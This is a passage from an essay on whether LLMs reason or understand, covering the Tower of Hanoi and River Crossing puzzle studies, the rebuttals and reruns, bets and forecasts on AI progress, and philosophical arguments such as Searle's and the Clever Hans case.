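On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model solved almost none of the hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

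Two other results were stranger. First, telling the models how to solve the puzzle didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi has simple recipes, including one that *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) puts in its prompts: write the move number in binary and find the rightmost 1, whose position shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, whose rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. A model given a recipe only has to carry it out, but when Shojaee and colleagues supplied one, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

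Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing.

A small, constant risk of error on each move can't explain the collapse. Suppose Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time (the paper reports near-perfect accuracy). If every move carried the same risk, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about

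0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%

of the time, but it almost never did. Something about larger puzzles makes each move more likely to go wrong.

### Objections and reruns

A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections.

The first objection was that the models ran out of room or chose to stop. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles, but eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the limit. They dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

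Lawsen was right on the second point. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing when they didn't find one. They removed those cases from a revised version of the paper, and pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, a case that can be solved.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admitted that the number of trials was small. The result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks contain programs for the puzzle.

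By the usual standards of authority, readers had good reason to back Apple's researchers over Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and had to correct an early calculation of how many tokens the solutions need. But Lawsen's point about the boat in River Crossing was still correct, and anyone could check it. That did not make the reply right about the Tower of Hanoi, and other researchers settled much of that question by running the puzzles again.

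In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each reply short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which suggests that output limits don't fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

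The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had little trouble when it held two. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because so few sequences of moves solve them. A puzzle's size therefore did not reliably predict its difficulty, and at least part of Apple's result was specific to the models tested.

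*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models also failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at roughly seven or eight disks. A month later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the task so that each call to an LLM handled one small step, and they chose each step by a vote among several calls. Without such checks, even an LLM that got 99.9999% of moves right would finish without an error only about 35% of the time.

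That result shows that a system built from LLMs can solve large puzzles. It doesn't show that one LLM can keep track of a long solution by itself, because the surrounding program did that. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives the best strategy and must write down each move and the resulting position, so the researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

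Newer models still did poorly on very deep problems when they couldn't use code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a different problem with adjustable depth. At a depth of 15, Sol solved all ten cases and Opus solved six. At 127, each solved three out of 100, and at 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. Allowing the use of code raised the success rate at large depths to 44 out of 50.

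In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of logic puzzles in a single reply, but 30% of a smaller set when it could check its work and continue. With extended thinking, being able to check and continue raised its score only from 29% to 33%.

The sceptical finding survived in a narrower form. LLMs still fail at long, exact calculations without tools, well before they run out of space. It doesn't follow that their reasoning is an illusion. Shojaee and colleagues didn't give the puzzles to people, and few people could dictate 255 moves without a mistake, even with pencil and paper. Most people would still say they understood the Tower of Hanoi if they could explain the method.

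### Forecasts and bets

Some sceptics have offered to bet on their views. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's optimism about AI. Musk never accepted, so the offer did not test either side's claims.

Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they chose. Some are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, while others include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if a panel of judges finds that AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

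These odds say more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. If Brundage thinks his chance of winning is *p*, the bet is worth making only if

2,000*p* > 20,000(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 91%. Marcus needs to think only that he has a better than 9% chance. In an early forecast, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus 83%. The bet is still open in December 2026, and Marcus wins if AI fails at any three of the ten tasks.

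The bet is also about what AI systems can achieve rather than what they understand. Even if a system wrote the prize-calibre book, Marcus could still be as doubtful as before that it understood any of it.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, which was probably right. *2025 in AI predictions* records that forecast alongside several optimistic ones that failed. One was Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another came from the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, defining AGI as a system that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

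Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but one miss is weak evidence against a 60% forecast, since such forecasts should fail two times in five.

Progress can also be fast but slower than forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In February 2026, the group behind it judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, according to a comment on the AI Futures blog.

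Predictions of slow progress have also come to look less likely. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes two researchers' offer to bet, at even odds, that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. One milestone was scoring over 80% on every subject in a well-known exam for LLMs. By early 2025, traders gave the researchers an 8% chance of winning.

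A record of predictions is more informative if the forecaster chooses them in advance and gives each a probability. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for ten predictions in five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each area, it gives one task about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one about 20%. If those probabilities are well judged, about five of the ten predictions should come true, while all ten coming true would mean the probabilities were too low.

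### What AI systems did in 2026, and what it means for older surveys

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence from 2026, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem open since 1859. McLaughlin's forecast was less than a year too early.

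In their reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier successes on problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős, noting that some had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove. Their other explanation, that AI systems search for and recombine known techniques, is harder to rule out. But many human proofs also combine known techniques, so anyone who offers this explanation needs to say what a system that understood mathematics would do differently.

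These achievements don't directly show what an LLM understands, and LLMs have also failed on long calculations. A mathematician can prove a deep theorem and still make mistakes in long division, but probably not as often as Sol 5.6 does without its tools.

Surveys taken before 2026 should be read with the systems of their time in mind. The 59% of Højer and colleagues' respondents who listed reasoning as something LLMs lack were judging the systems of late 2024, not ones that prove famous conjectures. They may not all have changed their minds since. Some may have been thinking of failures that newer systems no longer make, while others may have required guaranteed logical correctness, which an LLM alone still can't provide. Respondents weren't asked for their reasons, so there is no way to calculate what the figure would be today.

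The test results bear differently on the 2022 survey of language researchers, because it asked whether a text-only model could understand language in principle. Some researchers said no because they expected such models to keep failing at arithmetic and simple physics, and that reason no longer holds. The results don't undermine the objection that text lacks a connection to the world. They also don't vindicate the few researchers who believed scaling alone would be enough, since the newest systems also depend on training methods developed later.

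### Whether performance can ever show understanding

Many sceptics would reply that none of this matters, because performance never shows understanding. That is Searle's position, and it is consistent.

But anyone who holds it must also stop citing failures. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that an LLM understands the Tower of Hanoi, and is about to see whether it solves the puzzle. By the rules of probability,

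P(understands) = P(understands | solves) × P(solves) + P(understands | fails) × P(fails).

The sceptic puts the probability that the LLM understands at 20%, thinks success and failure on the test are equally likely, and would drop to 10% if the LLM failed. The sceptic must then rise to 30% if it succeeds, because the two possible estimates have to average to the current 20%. Success may be much weaker evidence than failure, especially if everyone expected it, but a sceptic can ignore it only if failure wouldn't change their estimate either.

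When asked why they had not let the models use tools, Shojaee and colleagues cited the Chinese room as showing that "it's entirely possible to use tools effectively without any real comprehension". The same thought experiment applies to solving the Tower of Hanoi without tools, since the man in the room could follow a rulebook for the puzzle. Their better reason for excluding tools is that they wanted to measure what the model could do alone.

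Optimists sometimes answer that a view no test could refute isn't worth discussing. That is a fair objection to critics who revise their predictions after every success by an AI system, but Searle's claim isn't a prediction, so people have to judge it by argument, as they do many claims in philosophy.

Optimists can make their own view just as unfalsifiable by attributing every wrong answer to a bad prompt, a length limit or a sensible decision to stop writing. Lawsen avoided this by proposing a different test and running it, though only on a small scale.

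Clever Hans, a horse Melanie Mitchell discusses in her Quanta Magazine interview, is the usual warning against trusting performance. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers, Hans could no longer answer. He had been watching for the slight movements people made when he reached the right number. Pfungst worked out what Hans would do if he were only responding to such cues, and arranged a test in which that would give the wrong answer. He didn't need to examine the horse's brain or decide what arithmetic really is.
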